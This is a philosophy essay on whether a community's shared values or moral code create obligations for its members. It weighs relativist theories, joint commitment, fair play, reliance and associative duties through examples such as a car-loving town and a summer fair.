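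Prinz's view helps to distinguish a moral code from a shared enthusiasm. The townspeople feel delight at a well-kept engine and sadness when a fine car goes to the scrapyard. But they feel no anger at the bus rider, and she feels no guilt, so there is no moral sentiment about owning a car. An awkward consequence of the view is that left-handedness seems to be wrong in a village where people feel disgust at left-handed children and teach those children to be ashamed. Prinz can answer that we may criticise a set of sentiments for resting on false beliefs, for being inconsistent or for making people's lives go badly. Superstition about left-handedness probably fails on all these counts. But these criticisms show that the villagers would do well to change their sentiments, not that left-handedness was never wrong there.

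In *Morality, Normativity, and Society*, David Copp (1995) avoids this problem by arguing that a moral code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over the alternatives, given its needs and values, rather than because the society already has it. A society needs its members to survive and cooperate, and it needs peace with its neighbours. Suppose the car-loving town accepts a rule that pedestrians must always give way, and small children keep getting hurt as a result. Another rule could serve the town's needs better, so the accepted one isn't justified, even if everybody in town believes in it.

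Copp's theory is the kind that Kagan describes as a relativised theory of the foundations of morality. On such a theory, the best set of rules is determined separately for each society, rather than once for everyone. Kagan sums this up by changing the proverb about Rome to say that we should do as the Romans *should* do, whatever they think they should do. He also doubts that the rules would differ much between societies, because human beings everywhere are vulnerable in the same ways and depend on one another. If he is right, the theory might give every society the same basic principles.

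Of the versions considered so far, Copp's seems the most plausible, because it allows that a whole society can be wrong about its duties. It is also the furthest from the community argument. The residents' values still matter, because the choice of a code partly depends on them. But a speaker can no longer prove that members have a duty by pointing to a rule in the community's code. She has to argue that the community would be rational to choose that rule.

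### Velleman on how mores could bind

The American philosopher David Velleman considers only the mores that communities actually have and tries to explain how they could give anyone a reason to act. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013), he compares "wrong" with "tall". A man who counts as tall among the Mbuti might be short among the Kikuyu, so we can't say whether he is tall until we pick a group to compare him with. Velleman thinks it likewise makes no sense to ask whether an act is wrong, except for members of some community.

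Mores seem to have no binding force. An anthropologist might write, "Female circumcision is permissible among the Kikuyu but not among the Mbuti," but nobody has a reason to do anything merely because that is true. The anthropologist could add that people conform because they fear punishment or want to belong. That would explain why conforming may be prudent, but it wouldn't make breaking the rules wrong. Unless Velleman can find some further force in mores, he has denied that there is a universal morality without finding any local ones.

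His solution starts from the philosopher John Perry's work on indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Suppose Velleman is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York and asks a stranger the way to Washington Square. "Straight ahead" is a useful answer. "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020" states the same fact, but it wouldn't help him if he had forgotten his name or the date. To guide someone, directions have to start from that person's position.

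Velleman thinks that when an Mbuti says a practice is wrong, she means "wrong for us" but leaves out "for us". On his view, the anthropologist who writes "wrong for the Mbuti" states the same fact in a form that doesn't guide anyone. So we should expect mores to seem to have no force in a textbook, and we can't conclude from this that they have none for the people who live by them.

That explains how a fact about a group can take the form of guidance, but not why its members should care. "Straight ahead" only helps a walker who wants to go to Washington Square. To explain why members should care, Velleman compares reasons with rocks. A rock has weight only where there is gravity, and "down" is just the direction in which gravity pulls. Similarly, he suggests, a fact has weight as a reason only where some force gives it weight, and what we ought to do is whatever that force draws us towards.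 The force is the same everywhere, but it pulls in different directions in different communities, as gravity does on opposite sides of the earth.

He proposes that this force is our drive to live with other people, which requires us to be intelligible to them. We have to guess quickly what others think and feel, so we assume that they are roughly like us, and they assume the same about us. To be understood, we need to have most of the attitudes that people around us expect. If you laughed at manhole covers, or took offence at things nobody else minded, people would find you too strange to deal with. Communities therefore converge on ordinary ways of thinking, feeling and acting, and these are their mores.

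Velleman says that people in Greenwich Village admire widely cited scholars, and that being one is a reason for his neighbours to admire someone, though it may not be a reason elsewhere. He thinks "She's a widely cited scholar" is a complete reason to admire her. The community's admiration for scholars is the standpoint from which her scholarship counts as a reason, not a further reason. In the same way, "heading south on Fifth Avenue" describes where a walker is and isn't part of the directions.

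On Velleman's theory, someone who says "we value it, so you must" wrongly offers the community's outlook as the reason. To persuade a neighbour to keep a promise, this person should talk about the promise and the person relying on it. Those facts will already have weight for the neighbour if he shares the community's outlook, and telling him that the community has that outlook won't give them weight if he doesn't.

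Velleman expects mores everywhere to be recognisably moral, because human beings can't help disliking pain and separation, and coordinating tends to favour arrangements that benefit everyone. For example, two people rowing a boat with one oar each go in circles unless they pull equally hard, so neither gains by slacking. He also thinks ways of life can be more or less advanced, depending on how well they enable people to understand themselves and each other. But he accepts that the Kikuyu may have reasons to practise female circumcision, and that outsiders can't say the Kikuyu have reason to stop unless that reason comes from the Kikuyu's own way of life.

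Velleman calls his account of mores "speculative sociology", and its weakest point is the step from being intelligible to being in the right. People have no trouble understanding a greedy mechanic who cheats a customer. Velleman can say that cheating clashes with other attitudes the mechanic must share to live among his neighbours, and often it will. But in the port that admires swindlers, a successful swindler is both intelligible and popular. Swindling seems wrong because it ruins the traveller, not because it makes the swindler hard to understand.

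### Whether "wrong" means "against our code"

It would be circular to try to make the repaired argument true by defining "morally required" as "believed by our community to be morally required". Under that definition, when the community believes that an act is required, it believes that the community believes that the act is required, and so on without end. We never get to a belief about the act itself. G. E. Moore (1912), in *Ethics*, objected on similar grounds to defining "right" as "thought right".

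Relativists can avoid the circularity by explaining what accepting a code involves without using the idea of a requirement. Harman does this with intentions and Prinz with emotions. A relativist could then say that "wrong" means "of a kind that most people in my society disapprove of". This isn't circular because disapproval, on such a view, is a feeling and not a belief about what is wrong.

Moore gives other arguments against this definition in the chapter *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements*. A person can be quite certain that her society doesn't approve of an act and still think that it is right. She can also know that people approve of it and be unsure whether it is right. If "right" meant "approved of in my society", she would be contradicting herself in the first case and would already know the answer in the second. Moore also points out that, on this definition, people from different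 societies could never disagree about whether an act was right, since each would be talking about their own society. Suikkanen illustrates the same problem with a dispute about whether it is wrong to type thank-you notes. If the definition were correct, someone from a more relaxed society could sensibly reply, "What you say is true but typing thank-you notes is not wrong!"

Moore says these arguments prove only that calling an act right is not the same as reporting that society approves of it. They don't prove that what a society approves of is never right, or even that it isn't always right. He then asks why anyone would still believe that approval and rightness always go together, since that would be a strange coincidence.

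Most contemporary relativists would agree with Moore about meaning. Harman wrote in 2012 that moral relativism "is not a theory of what people mean by their moral judgements". People could talk about water long before they knew that it was H₂O, and a relativist can likewise say that a group's code is what makes acts wrong, whether or not the members know it. There would then be no coincidence to explain. This is a good reply, but it gives up the quickest argument for relativism, which is that the theory follows from the meaning of "wrong". Relativists must instead show that their theory explains things better than its rivals do.

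The disagreement problem is harder to avoid. Harman suggests that when two relativists argue about whether hurting animals is wrong, each presupposes that the other accepts the same morality. If they learn otherwise, they should specify which morality they mean when they call something wrong. That may be good advice for relativists, but it doesn't fit arguments about slavery well, because most people would go on calling slavery wrong after learning that the slaveholder's code permitted it, and wouldn't think they had misused the word.

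### Southwood on moral and conventional judgements

The philosopher Nicholas Southwood has a different reason for thinking that a community's practices are the wrong kind of support for a moral judgement. Most people, even as children, see a difference between saying that something is wrong and saying that it isn't done here, but the difference has been hard to define. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Southwood reviews attempts to locate it in the form or subject matter of the principles, finds serious difficulties with both, and argues that it lies in the grounds for the judgements.

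W. A. Edmundson explains the proposal in a review on Jotwell. At a formal dinner where custom requires guests to pass the port to the left, someone who says "You mustn't pass it to the right" makes a conventional judgement, because she would have to mention the custom if asked why. Someone who says that rape is wrong makes a moral judgement, because she doesn't rely on any custom and would say the same if rape were common. A moral judgement can still mention a practice if the practice only triggers a principle that doesn't depend on it. "Keep left in England, or you'll kill someone" is a moral judgement because it rests on a principle against killing people.

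If Southwood is right, someone who says "you must, because our code requires it" and gives no other reason is making a conventional judgement. She may be right about the code, as a referee may be right about the offside rule, but she hasn't said that the act is morally wrong. She could add that people have relied on the code, or that breaking it would insult somebody, but then her judgement would rest on a principle about reliance or insult.

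Southwood's account is about what people have in mind when they judge, and he leaves open the possibility that moral judgements are really conventional ones that we mistakenly treat as independent of social practice. A relativist can therefore say that people condemn cruelty without thinking about any practice, although a practice is what makes cruelty wrong. But this doesn't help someone who argues from the code, because they openly cite the practice. The relativist also has to say that people are mistaken when they insist cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

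### Codes that apply to everyone, and people who want to change them

Kagan argues that a rule such as "lying is forbidden" seems to cover everyone, not only members of the society that accepts it. Suppose one society's code permits everybody to tell white lies and another's forbids everybody to tell them. If relativism is true, both codes are mistaken, because each is right about its own members and wrong about the rest of humanity. Relativism, which was supposed to respect every code, would then imply that nearly all of them contain errors.

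The natural reply is that moral rules contain a hidden limit. "The church is on the left" sounds complete, but it always means to the left from somewhere, and small children take a while to realise this. Similarly, "lying is forbidden" might mean "forbidden for members of our society", even if the members have never noticed. Velleman's "wrong for us" contains the same kind of limit. But Kagan points out that no society can then be wrong about its basic principles. If a society's code permits slavery, and the permission covers only its own members, relativism implies that the code is correct. A society that condemns slavery and one that practises it don't disagree. Kagan adds that many relativists are comfortable with this, since the speakers of a language can't all be wrong about its grammar either.

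The narrower claim is uncomfortable when somebody wants to change the code. In a society whose code permits slavery, a reformer who says that slavery is wrong seems mistaken by definition. Kagan offers the relativist two replies. The reformer may be correcting a misunderstanding of the code, as when people accept that all human beings deserve respect but haven't seen what that implies. Or she may be wrong at first and become right by persuading people, much as an ungrammatical expression becomes grammatical once enough people use it.

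Some reformers do point out what people's other principles imply, and the first reply covers those cases. On the second reply, slavery became wrong only once enough people condemned it, which oddly means that the reformer talked the early converts into a false belief. The people who changed their minds thought they were discovering something about slavery, not helping to change the rules.

Relativists could also ask whose code it was. Few of the enslaved people in these societies can have accepted a code that let others own them. If their attitudes count, it is less clear that the society's code ever permitted slavery. But relativists then need a reason to count them that doesn't depend on the masters' view of who belonged to the society. It seems obvious that the enslaved should count because slavery harmed them most, but this is a moral reason that would hold whatever the code contained.

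Reformers are less of a problem for Copp, because a society may accept a code it would not be rational in choosing. A reformer's claim rests on what the society needs, so she can be right from the start even if most of her neighbours have never agreed with her.

### Belonging to several groups, and travelling

Someone who must follow her community's code needs to know which community that is. Kagan imagines an American who is also a Hindu and a member of the Mob. Should he follow the code of the largest group, the smallest, or the one he identifies with most? Kagan doesn't think the relativist has an obvious answer. The Duke of Wellington faced a real case of this problem when he challenged Winchilsea to a duel, because English law treated killing in a duel as murder and many of his fellow Christians condemned duelling as a sin.

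Velleman writes as if everyone belonged to exactly one community, and admits in a note that this is a false but helpful idealisation. Harman allows that a person can accept two moralities at once, like Antigone in the Greek play, who has to choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. Someone judging her by one morality can truly say she acted wrongly, and someone judging her by the other can truly say she didn't. This may describe her situation well, but it doesn't help her decide.

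Travel raises a similar question. "When in Rome, do as the Romans do" suggests that the code of the place counts, so that a basic duty could change when you cross a border. Kagan thinks most relativists mean that the code of your own society counts, even when you travel. In that case, two people at the same table in Rome can have different basic duties to the same waiter. Another question is whether to apply the code of the person acting or of the person judging. Suikkanen, who belongs to both Finnish and British communities, asks what would make it true that Andrew, an American, acts wrongly by carrying a concealed handgun. It could be Suikkanen's own standards or those of Andrew's community. The community argument needs the standards of Andrew's community, because it is supposed to establish what a community's members must do.

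These questions matter more to the argument than to relativism in general. A philosopher can leave them open and still think some form of relativism is true. But someone who tells a neighbour "our code requires this of you" has already assumed that the neighbour belongs to the group and that no other group's code takes priority for her.

### Park's defence

Few philosophers defend the simplest form of relativism, on which an act is right if the agent's culture approves of it and wrong if the culture disapproves. Seungbae Park (2011) defends it in *Defense of Cultural Relativism*, where he replies to eight standard objections, mostly by developing Harman's comparison between morality and motion. A driver is moving in relation to the road and at rest in relation to his passenger, and it would be silly to ask which is the real answer. Park argues that an act can likewise be right in relation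 to one culture and wrong in relation to another.

Narrowing the claim to a community's moral code answers several objections. If every culture forbids torturing babies for fun, the relativist can agree that it is wrong everywhere. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, was wrong in relation to the culture of his time and right in relation to ours. A Christian American who has an abortion acts rightly in relation to American culture and wrongly in relation to Christianity, and there is no contradiction once we say which code we mean. Park says any number of people can make a culture, because any collection of objects can serve as a frame of reference.

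Critics also object that on this view Hitler acted rightly if Nazi culture approved, and that the serial killer Ted Bundy could have made his murders right by gathering a few admirers. Park accepts that any act can become right relative to some culture, and says our horror comes from judging by our own. He adds that if Hitler had been a relativist, he wouldn't have attacked the Jews, because he wouldn't have believed German culture superior. But people can attack others out of greed or fear without thinking themselves superior. Park also holds that tolerance is a duty only in cultures that require it, so he can't say that a Nazi relativist would have had a duty to be tolerant.

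Andrei Cornea objected in 2012 that morality isn't enough like motion, since, for example, the speed of light is the same in every frame of reference. Park (2014), in *Cultural Relativism and the Theory of Relativity*, answers that the comparison is meant to clarify relativism, not to prove it. He thinks the proof comes from Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need. Relativists and absolutists can both explain moral agreement and disagreement, but only absolutists assume standards that exist independently of cultures.

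Relativism's simplicity counts in its favor only if it explains everything that needs explaining. It explains moral opinions, but it does less well with the thought that Bundy's victims had a complaint against him however many friends he had. Park will say that this thought just expresses our culture. But the comparison with motion makes it hard to see why any of these relative facts should matter to anyone. A driver can agree that he is moving at 30 km/h in relation to a passing bicycle without having any reason to care, and Bundy could have agreed in the same way that he was acting wrongly in relation to American culture. Park says that when our cultures conflict, our interests determine which we use as a standard. If so, the code doesn't oblige people who would prefer a different standard, and the community argument needs it to.

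### What becomes of the bus rider

The bus rider is not a counterexample to the claim that members must do what their community's moral code requires. The town's code has no rule about owning cars, so the claim does not imply that she must own one. A counterexample would need a community whose code requires something its members are plainly not obliged to do, and the codes of duellists and slaveholders are better candidates.

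If the town acquired such a rule, neighbours would begin to treat people without cars as cheats, and most of those people would feel ashamed. On Park's simple version, the bus rider would then do wrong by taking the bus. On Harman's, it would depend on whether she accepted the rule or would accept it if she thought clearly. For Copp, it would depend on whether the town would be rational to choose the rule, and it probably wouldn't be, since the rule would burden poorer households and do little to help people live together. Velleman leaves room for exceptions. He says someone who takes bottle caps seriously as a hobby remains perfectly intelligible, and a woman who just prefers the bus shouldn't be much harder to understand.

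Some relativists would rule out bad codes from the start. Isidora Stojanovic, in a chapter also called *Relativism*, gives the example of excluding any code that permits genocide. She thinks the most pressing question for these relativists may be what such limits rest on. If the limits hold everywhere, then part of morality isn't relative, but if they hold only relative to something else, there could be a group to which they don't apply.

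Whichever version we choose, it doesn't matter how deeply the town loves cars or how many people share that love unless people also accept a moral rule about owning cars. The same goes for the father who told his daughter that the family had always cared about education. To use the repaired argument, he would have to show that the family thinks it wrong not to go to university, and then defend the claim that the family's belief makes it wrong for her not to go.

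## Looking for other grounds that bind members

Sometimes a person does owe her group something that the group values. Suppose the daughter told her parents she would go to university, and they sold their caravan to pay the fees. If she dropped the plan in September without a word, they would have a fair complaint, based on what she said and what they gave up because of it. Parents who had never cared about education, and who sold the caravan only because she begged them to, could make the same complaint.

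Cases like this are easier to judge if we imagine that the community stopped valuing the thing and nothing else changed. If the duty would remain, something else creates it, and we need to know what that other ground requires, whom it binds and when it lapses. Promises and reliance are obvious possibilities. Philosophers have also appealed to fairness between people who share a burden, and to membership in a group.

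### Committing ourselves together

Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment comes closest to showing that a group's values bind its members. The theory starts with an individual's decision. For example, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and is cross with herself when she notices. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, concludes that even a decision made on a whim commits the person who makes it, so that, other things being equal, she makes a mistake if she acts against it. But she can free herself at any time by changing her mind.

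Gilbert thinks that several people can commit themselves as one, in the following way:

1. Each person openly shows that she is ready to be committed together with the others. Bob asks Lily to dance, for instance, and she says yes.
2. They all know that everyone has done this, and know that the others know. At that point the joint commitment exists, and nobody has to do anything more.
3. Each must now help the group to behave, as far as possible, like a single person with the goal, belief or value in question.
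4. No one can cancel the commitment alone. Unless they have some special understanding, the parties have to cancel it together.
5. Each can demand that the others do their part, and rebuke them if they don't.

Values fit the same pattern. In *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, De Vecchi (2015) explains that for Gilbert, having a value means believing that something has a certain worth, and a group shares a value when its members jointly commit to believing this as a body.

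The members of the committee that runs a town's fair might commit themselves in this way to the view that the fair is the best thing about the town. They don't all have to believe it privately. In one of Gilbert's examples, Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, she mustn't act amazed or say something scornful. Similarly, a committee member who finds the fair dull shouldn't run it down, at least to the rest of the committee, but she doesn't have to enjoy it.

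De Vecchi objects that Gilbert neglects what is special about values, since people could jointly commit themselves to any other belief in the same way. On Gilbert's theory, a joint commitment binds people whether or not the fair has any worth or anyone loves it. A town that loved its fair but had made no such commitment would not be bound by that love.

The fifth step gives people what Gilbert calls the standing to demand and to rebuke. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert describes Marta and José walking together. If José stops, Marta has the standing to rebuke him, but a passer-by doesn't. For Gilbert, to say that Marta has this standing is to say that José has an obligation to her. Someone can have the standing to make a demand without being justified in making it. If José stops because he feels faint, Marta still has the standing to rebuke him, but she shouldn't do so.

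Stephen Darwall thinks that moral obligation involves standing of this kind. Gilbert thinks that people can also have this standing where no moral obligation exists. Two criminals who plan a burglary together commit themselves to each other, and either can rebuke the other for not turning up, although neither ought to go.

In a review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz doubts that such commitments always give people a reason to act. In one of Gilbert's cases, Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert agrees that Jack has no moral duty to keep quiet, but thinks he has an obligation of some kind, because Carol can cite his promise if he picks up the phone. Lefkowitz compares Carol with Fran, who also robbed Jack but didn't make him promise anything. It would be bizarre for Fran to rebuke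 him for calling the police, and less bizarre for Carol to. Lefkowitz thinks Jack still has no reason to keep quiet, and that the comparison shows only that Carol's rebuke would make sense.

Lefkowitz seems to be right about Jack. But even if Gilbert is right, joint commitment isn't enough for the community argument, which is supposed to show that a member would do something morally wrong. To get from a joint commitment to a moral duty, we have to add a moral principle, for instance that people ought to keep faith with those they have made plans with. That principle would apply equally to any joint plan, including one to repaint a shed.

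In *Joint Commitment*, a review of a collection of Gilbert's essays, Miller suspects that the theory is superfluous. If Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill, their agreement already explains what they owe each other. And people can apparently act together without owing each other anything. Miller imagines two strangers locked in adjacent hotel rooms with no way to communicate. Both know that a device in the wall will give each of them a chocolate bar if they both insert a key within five minutes. They will surely do it, but if one of them gets distracted by a fly, the other has grounds only for irritation.

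Gilbert could reasonably reply to the chocolate case that the strangers aren't acting together, since each is just predicting what the other will do. Miller's point about Ned and Olive is harder to answer, and it means that when someone appeals to "our shared commitment", we should first ask whether there was an agreement.

It is also hard to see how a whole town could be jointly committed. According to Lefkowitz, Gilbert thinks that strangers can be, if they think of themselves as one population, such as "people living on the island", and all of them have expressed their readiness to be jointly committed and know that the others have. She thinks it is an empirical question whether a given population meets these conditions. People who merely love cars needn't have expressed any such readiness to anyone.

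Critics also think the theory makes everyday rules sound too much like contracts. The philosopher Laura Valentini, for instance, finds it odd to tell a queue-jumper that he has broken a joint commitment, because he wouldn't know which commitment you meant. A 2024 version of the theory no longer requires expressions of readiness. Under this version, a group is jointly committed to a norm if every member believes that people ought to follow it, intends it to serve as a standard, and accepts that the others may criticise her on the group's behalf. People can pick up these attitudes as children.

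This is an improvement because it explains why "we don't do that here" has more force coming from a member of your own choir than from a stranger who approves of the choir's rules. But it applies only to norms, not to things a group merely loves. It also doesn't cover dissenters, because someone who won't accept the criticism doesn't meet the definition. The obligations become moral only indirectly, because members depend on one another to keep up a practice that matters to them.

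### Paying for what others provide

The couple new to town haven't committed themselves to anything, but their neighbours might still say that they ought to help with the summer fair if they are going to enjoy it.

*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) quotes H. L. A. Hart's 1955 statement of the principle behind this complaint. Hart held that when people run a joint enterprise according to rules, and so restrict their own freedom, they "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". John Rawls added that the enterprise must be just, and that people owe their part only if they have accepted its benefits.

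Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, replied by imagining that you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. Some of them find a public address system and decide to entertain everybody with it. They draw up a list that gives each adult one day of the year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and you have laughed at the jokes. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, because you may have known all along that a year of broadcasts wasn't worth a day of your time.

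Suppose the broadcasts are worth slightly more to you than the day you would give up for them. Nozick still doubts that you owe it, since other people may enjoy them far more than you do, or you may be holding out for a different sort of programme. He also imagines people who throw books into your house and then demand payment. He argues that if individuals can't create a debt this way, neither can a group.

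A. John Simmons thinks Nozick's examples show only that *receiving* a benefit doesn't bind anyone, and that accepting one can. In his own example, a neighbourhood's tap water turns yellow and a majority votes to dig a well. Jones angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it. Once the others have dug and paid for the well, he sneaks out every night and takes some water home. He never consented, but he plainly owes his share.

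Simmons holds that people accept a benefit if they try to get it, or if they take it willingly and knowingly. People who think a benefit isn't worth the burden don't take it willingly in this sense. The broadcasts are also hard to avoid, since you would have to stay indoors with the windows shut. Simmons adds that a fair share should be proportionate to the benefit, so even someone who did accept the broadcasts might owe only an hour at the microphone, while the enthusiasts did a day and a half.

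Simmons's version of the principle is narrow, because we receive many important benefits, such as law and order, whether we accept them or not. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, therefore argues that receiving such goods can be enough to create an obligation, on three conditions. The goods must be worth the effort required of the recipients, we must be able to presume that everyone needs them for a satisfactory life, and the benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed. Nozick's broadcasts fail the second condition, since people can live satisfactory lives without them. Garrett Cullity also argues that refusing to pay for unsolicited public goods can be unfair.

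Whichever view is right about law and order, a summer fair is closer to the broadcasts. Suppose the fair costs £2,000, the town has 100 households, and all of them come:

- A fair share is £2,000 ÷ 100 = £20 per household. If one household doesn't pay, the other 99 must pay about £20.20 each. That is only 20p extra, but together they have covered the missing £20.
- If half the households come for both days and half for only one, proportionate shares would be about £26.67 and £13.33.
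- If 20 households stay at home, the other 80 owe £25 each. The households at home may hear the band through an open window, but they haven't accepted anything, and nobody needs a brass band for a satisfactory life.

The new couple therefore owe about £20, or perhaps two hours on the gate, if they go to the fair, and nothing if they don't. They don't owe any enthusiasm. A man who pays his £20 has done his part even if he thought the fair was dreadful, and loving the fair doesn't excuse a woman who slips in without paying. Paying ends the debt, and the couple can stay away next year. They owe less, or nothing, if the committee has spent half the money on its own dinner.

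Klosko thinks fairness has the advantage of settling how much people owe. In *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, he argues that theories based on gratitude or tacit consent have trouble doing this. The advantage applies to the fair too, because if the neighbours say only that "we all love the fair", the couple can't tell whether they should buy a ticket or give up every weekend in June.

### Letting people rely on you

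People can acquire obligations without agreeing to anything or taking any benefit. Gilbert imagines regularly giving food to a homeless person near her house. She hasn't promised to continue, or even decided to, but the person has come to rely on her, so perhaps she now ought to. She distinguishes this from a joint commitment because neither of them willed it. Any commitment she has comes from ordinary moral considerations about what she has already done. So reliance, unlike joint commitment, can directly create a moral duty.

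People's expecting us to do something isn't enough to oblige us to do it. According to a well-known story, people in Königsberg set their clocks by Kant's afternoon walk, but he wouldn't have wronged them by staying at home with a cold. It seems to matter whether we have led people to count on us, and whether we know that they will lose something if we stop.

Simmons similarly points out that people who go along with a scheme lead others to expect that they will carry on, but haven't necessarily undertaken to. An alto who has sung with the same choir every week for ten years hasn't promised to sing for another year. But if she knows the others have hired a hall for a piece that needs her, she shouldn't walk out the night before. She can leave after the concert, or sooner if she gives them time to find another alto. When others rely on us, we usually owe them a warning or some help with the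 loss, and that obligation ends once they have had a fair chance to make other arrangements.

The father with the caravan can appeal to reliance because his daughter told him she would go to university. If he had assumed it and sold the caravan without asking her, he would have lost just as much, but she wouldn't have led him to do it. She would still act badly if she watched him sell it after secretly deciding not to go. But she would then owe him the truth, which she could tell him without going to university.

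Thinking about reliance also helps to identify whom a person wrongs. Nieswandt (2018), in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, discusses Thomas Scanlon's objection to theories on which I must keep my promise to you because breaking it would damage the practice of promising. On such a theory, I would wrong everyone who contributes to the practice and benefits from it, including me, when the person I have wronged is obviously you. Telling the alto that she must stay because the town values music makes a similar mistake. If she walks out, she wrongs the other singers and the people who have bought tickets, but not the town's music lovers who were going to spend the evening at home.

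Customs affect what people can reasonably count on. In some places a nod at the right moment amounts to a promise, and a stranger who nods out of politeness may mislead someone. Nieswandt reports that the philosopher Erin Taylor thinks we need the practice of promising to tell which expectations are legitimate. A community can therefore help determine what someone's conduct leads others to expect, but the expectation must still come from her conduct.

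### Belonging to the group

Nobody chooses their parents, and few people choose their country. *Comment on Margaret Gilbert* raises this objection to Gilbert's theory, noting that people can abandon their families but will always be the children of particular parents. If children owe their parents something anyway, the relationship itself may create the duty.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a view like this in *Law's Empire* (1986). He thought that social practices attach responsibilities to membership in a family, a circle of friends or a nation, and that people can have these "associative obligations" without having chosen them. But he thought the obligations hold only if the members see the responsibilities as special to their group, as owed by each member to every other, and as based on concern for one another's well-being. The practice must also show equal concern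 for all members. If a family lets its sons choose their own wives but picks husbands for its daughters because it thinks girls matter less, it can't appeal to an associative obligation when a daughter refuses.

None of these conditions refers to what the group values. On Dworkin's view, the father has to point to a family practice of looking after one another and explain why his daughter's going to university is part of it. It would be much easier to explain why she should visit her grandmother in hospital.

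Simmons denies that merely belonging to a group binds anyone to the schemes its other members set up. He imagines a neighbourhood that assigns all its residents some gardening on weekends. Willie, who rents a flat there, enjoys the tidy streets but would rather have untidy ones than give up his free time. He counts as a member only because the council voted to include tenants. Sam, a salesman, works in the neighbourhood every day and enjoys the flowers at least as much as Willie does. If the council made Sam an honorary member because it was fond of him, it would be laughable for the council to order him to weed the verges, and Simmons sees no important difference between him and Willie.

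Dworkin's defenders can answer that the council has only given Willie and Sam a label, whereas a daughter and her parents have a history of caring for each other. This difference does make family duties more plausible than duties to a neighbourhood council. But if family duties depend on that history, a daughter whose parents abandoned her at birth would owe them little, although she is just as much their child.

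Taylor, in *All Together Now*, makes a stronger claim for social roles. The argument has three parts:

1. People need some system of social institutions, such as families and courts, in order to have many important goods. Any such system includes roles with norms attached to them.
2. A norm is "morally efficient" if following it doesn't violate more important moral considerations in typical cases. It may fail, for example, by demanding too much of people, by exploiting some of them, or by leaving them too little freedom.
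3. Every norm in the system is a pro tanto moral duty unless it fails this test. A norm that fails has no moral force at all.

Taylor compares these norms to laws. If a legal system is necessary and reasonably just, we don't need a separate proof that each of its statutes is necessary. A norm that parents should give some preference to their own children probably passes the test, but a norm that they should bind their daughters' feet doesn't. Unusual cases don't affect whether a norm passes, so neighbours can normally be obliged to lend you sugar even if one of them has a good excuse today.

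Taylor is not worried by Nozick's broadcast example. Even if it is wrong to make people take a turn at the microphone, we can't infer from that whether they must pay their taxes, because we have to judge each norm by its effects in the society that actually has it.

Taylor's theory gives more support than the others to someone who says "that's how we do things here, so you should", because anyone who refuses has to show what is wrong with the norm. But it may create duties too easily. Suppose a town expects every household to hang out a blue pennant on the mayor's birthday. Pennants are cheap and harm nobody, so the norm seems to pass. Yet it is hard to believe that a household that doesn't hang one out has failed in even a weak moral duty. Taylor could say that a pointless norm interferes too much with people's freedom to decide for themselves. This seems right, but it means a norm must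 have some point before it binds anybody, which weakens the presumption in its favour.

In any case, Taylor's presumption applies only to norms, and a town can love something without having any norm about it.

### Whether any of this could require a car

The bus rider hasn't agreed to buy a car or shown that she is ready to share a commitment to one. If she joined the motor club, she would take on some obligations to it, which might include paying a subscription and not complaining about noise at meetings. The club could require its members to own cars, but then she could decline to join, and the club can't enrol the whole town without asking.

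Fairness doesn't require her to own an old car either. She may enjoy watching the old cars go by, but she can't easily avoid that benefit, and people can live well without it. If she goes to the annual rally, she owes her share of what it costs, but buying a car wouldn't pay that share.

Someone who has a car can come closer to having such a duty. Suppose a resident has driven her neighbour to the hospital every Tuesday for two years. Before she sells the car, she ought to warn him, and perhaps help him find another lift. But she could help by paying for a taxi, and her duty to him would be the same in a town that hated cars. Nobody relies on the bus rider in this way.

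Membership doesn't oblige residents to own cars, because the town has no norm requiring it. If the town acquired one, the norm would probably fail Taylor's test, since cars are expensive and some residents can't afford one or can't drive. It also wouldn't meet Dworkin's conditions unless it somehow expressed concern for everyone in town, including the people it left in debt.

The bus rider does have one obligation about cars that depends on a social practice. If she scrapes a neighbour's car door with her shopping trolley, the rules of private property require her to pay for the repair. As Nieswandt's account explains, she owes the money simply because she damaged something of his, provided that property is a justified practice. She would owe it even if he were the only person in town who liked cars.

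## Respect for other people's commitments: visitors, outsiders and dissenters

The bus rider owes her neighbour for the scraped door because she scraped it. Promises, reliance and fair shares also bind people through something they have done. A tourist who has just arrived has no such history with the people she meets. Yet tourists who visit a Hindu temple usually take off their shoes at the door, and many would feel they had done wrong if they kept them on. They don't share the religion and haven't promised the worshippers anything. Perhaps the worshippers' caring about the rule is enough to oblige visitors to follow it.

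### Whether a norm can be a reason in itself

On the deflationary view, a social norm never creates a moral obligation by itself, but only signals or triggers other reasons. We ought to stop at red lights because driving through them endangers people. We ought to tip where waiters count on tips because it is wrong to disappoint legitimate expectations, and we ought to pay taxes because it is unfair to enjoy public services at other people's expense.

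Norms still make a difference on this view, since no waiter would count on tips without a norm of tipping. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini tests whether the norm itself matters by imagining that it is gone and nothing else has changed. If drivers stopped at red lights purely from habit, and nobody thought that anyone ought to, driving through would be just as dangerous, so the danger explains why it is wrong.

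A norm can also remain when breaking it disappoints no expectation. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024), Valentini imagines a waiter who knows that a particular customer never tips. The customer still breaks the norm by leaving nothing, but the waiter expected nothing from him. A deflationist has to find another reason why the customer should tip, such as the waiter's low pay, or accept that he does nothing wrong.

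Many moral philosophers seem to hold the deflationary view without defending it. The view is appealing because it explains why nobody has to obey a norm that keeps women out of a profession. There is no good reason behind such a norm for it to signal.

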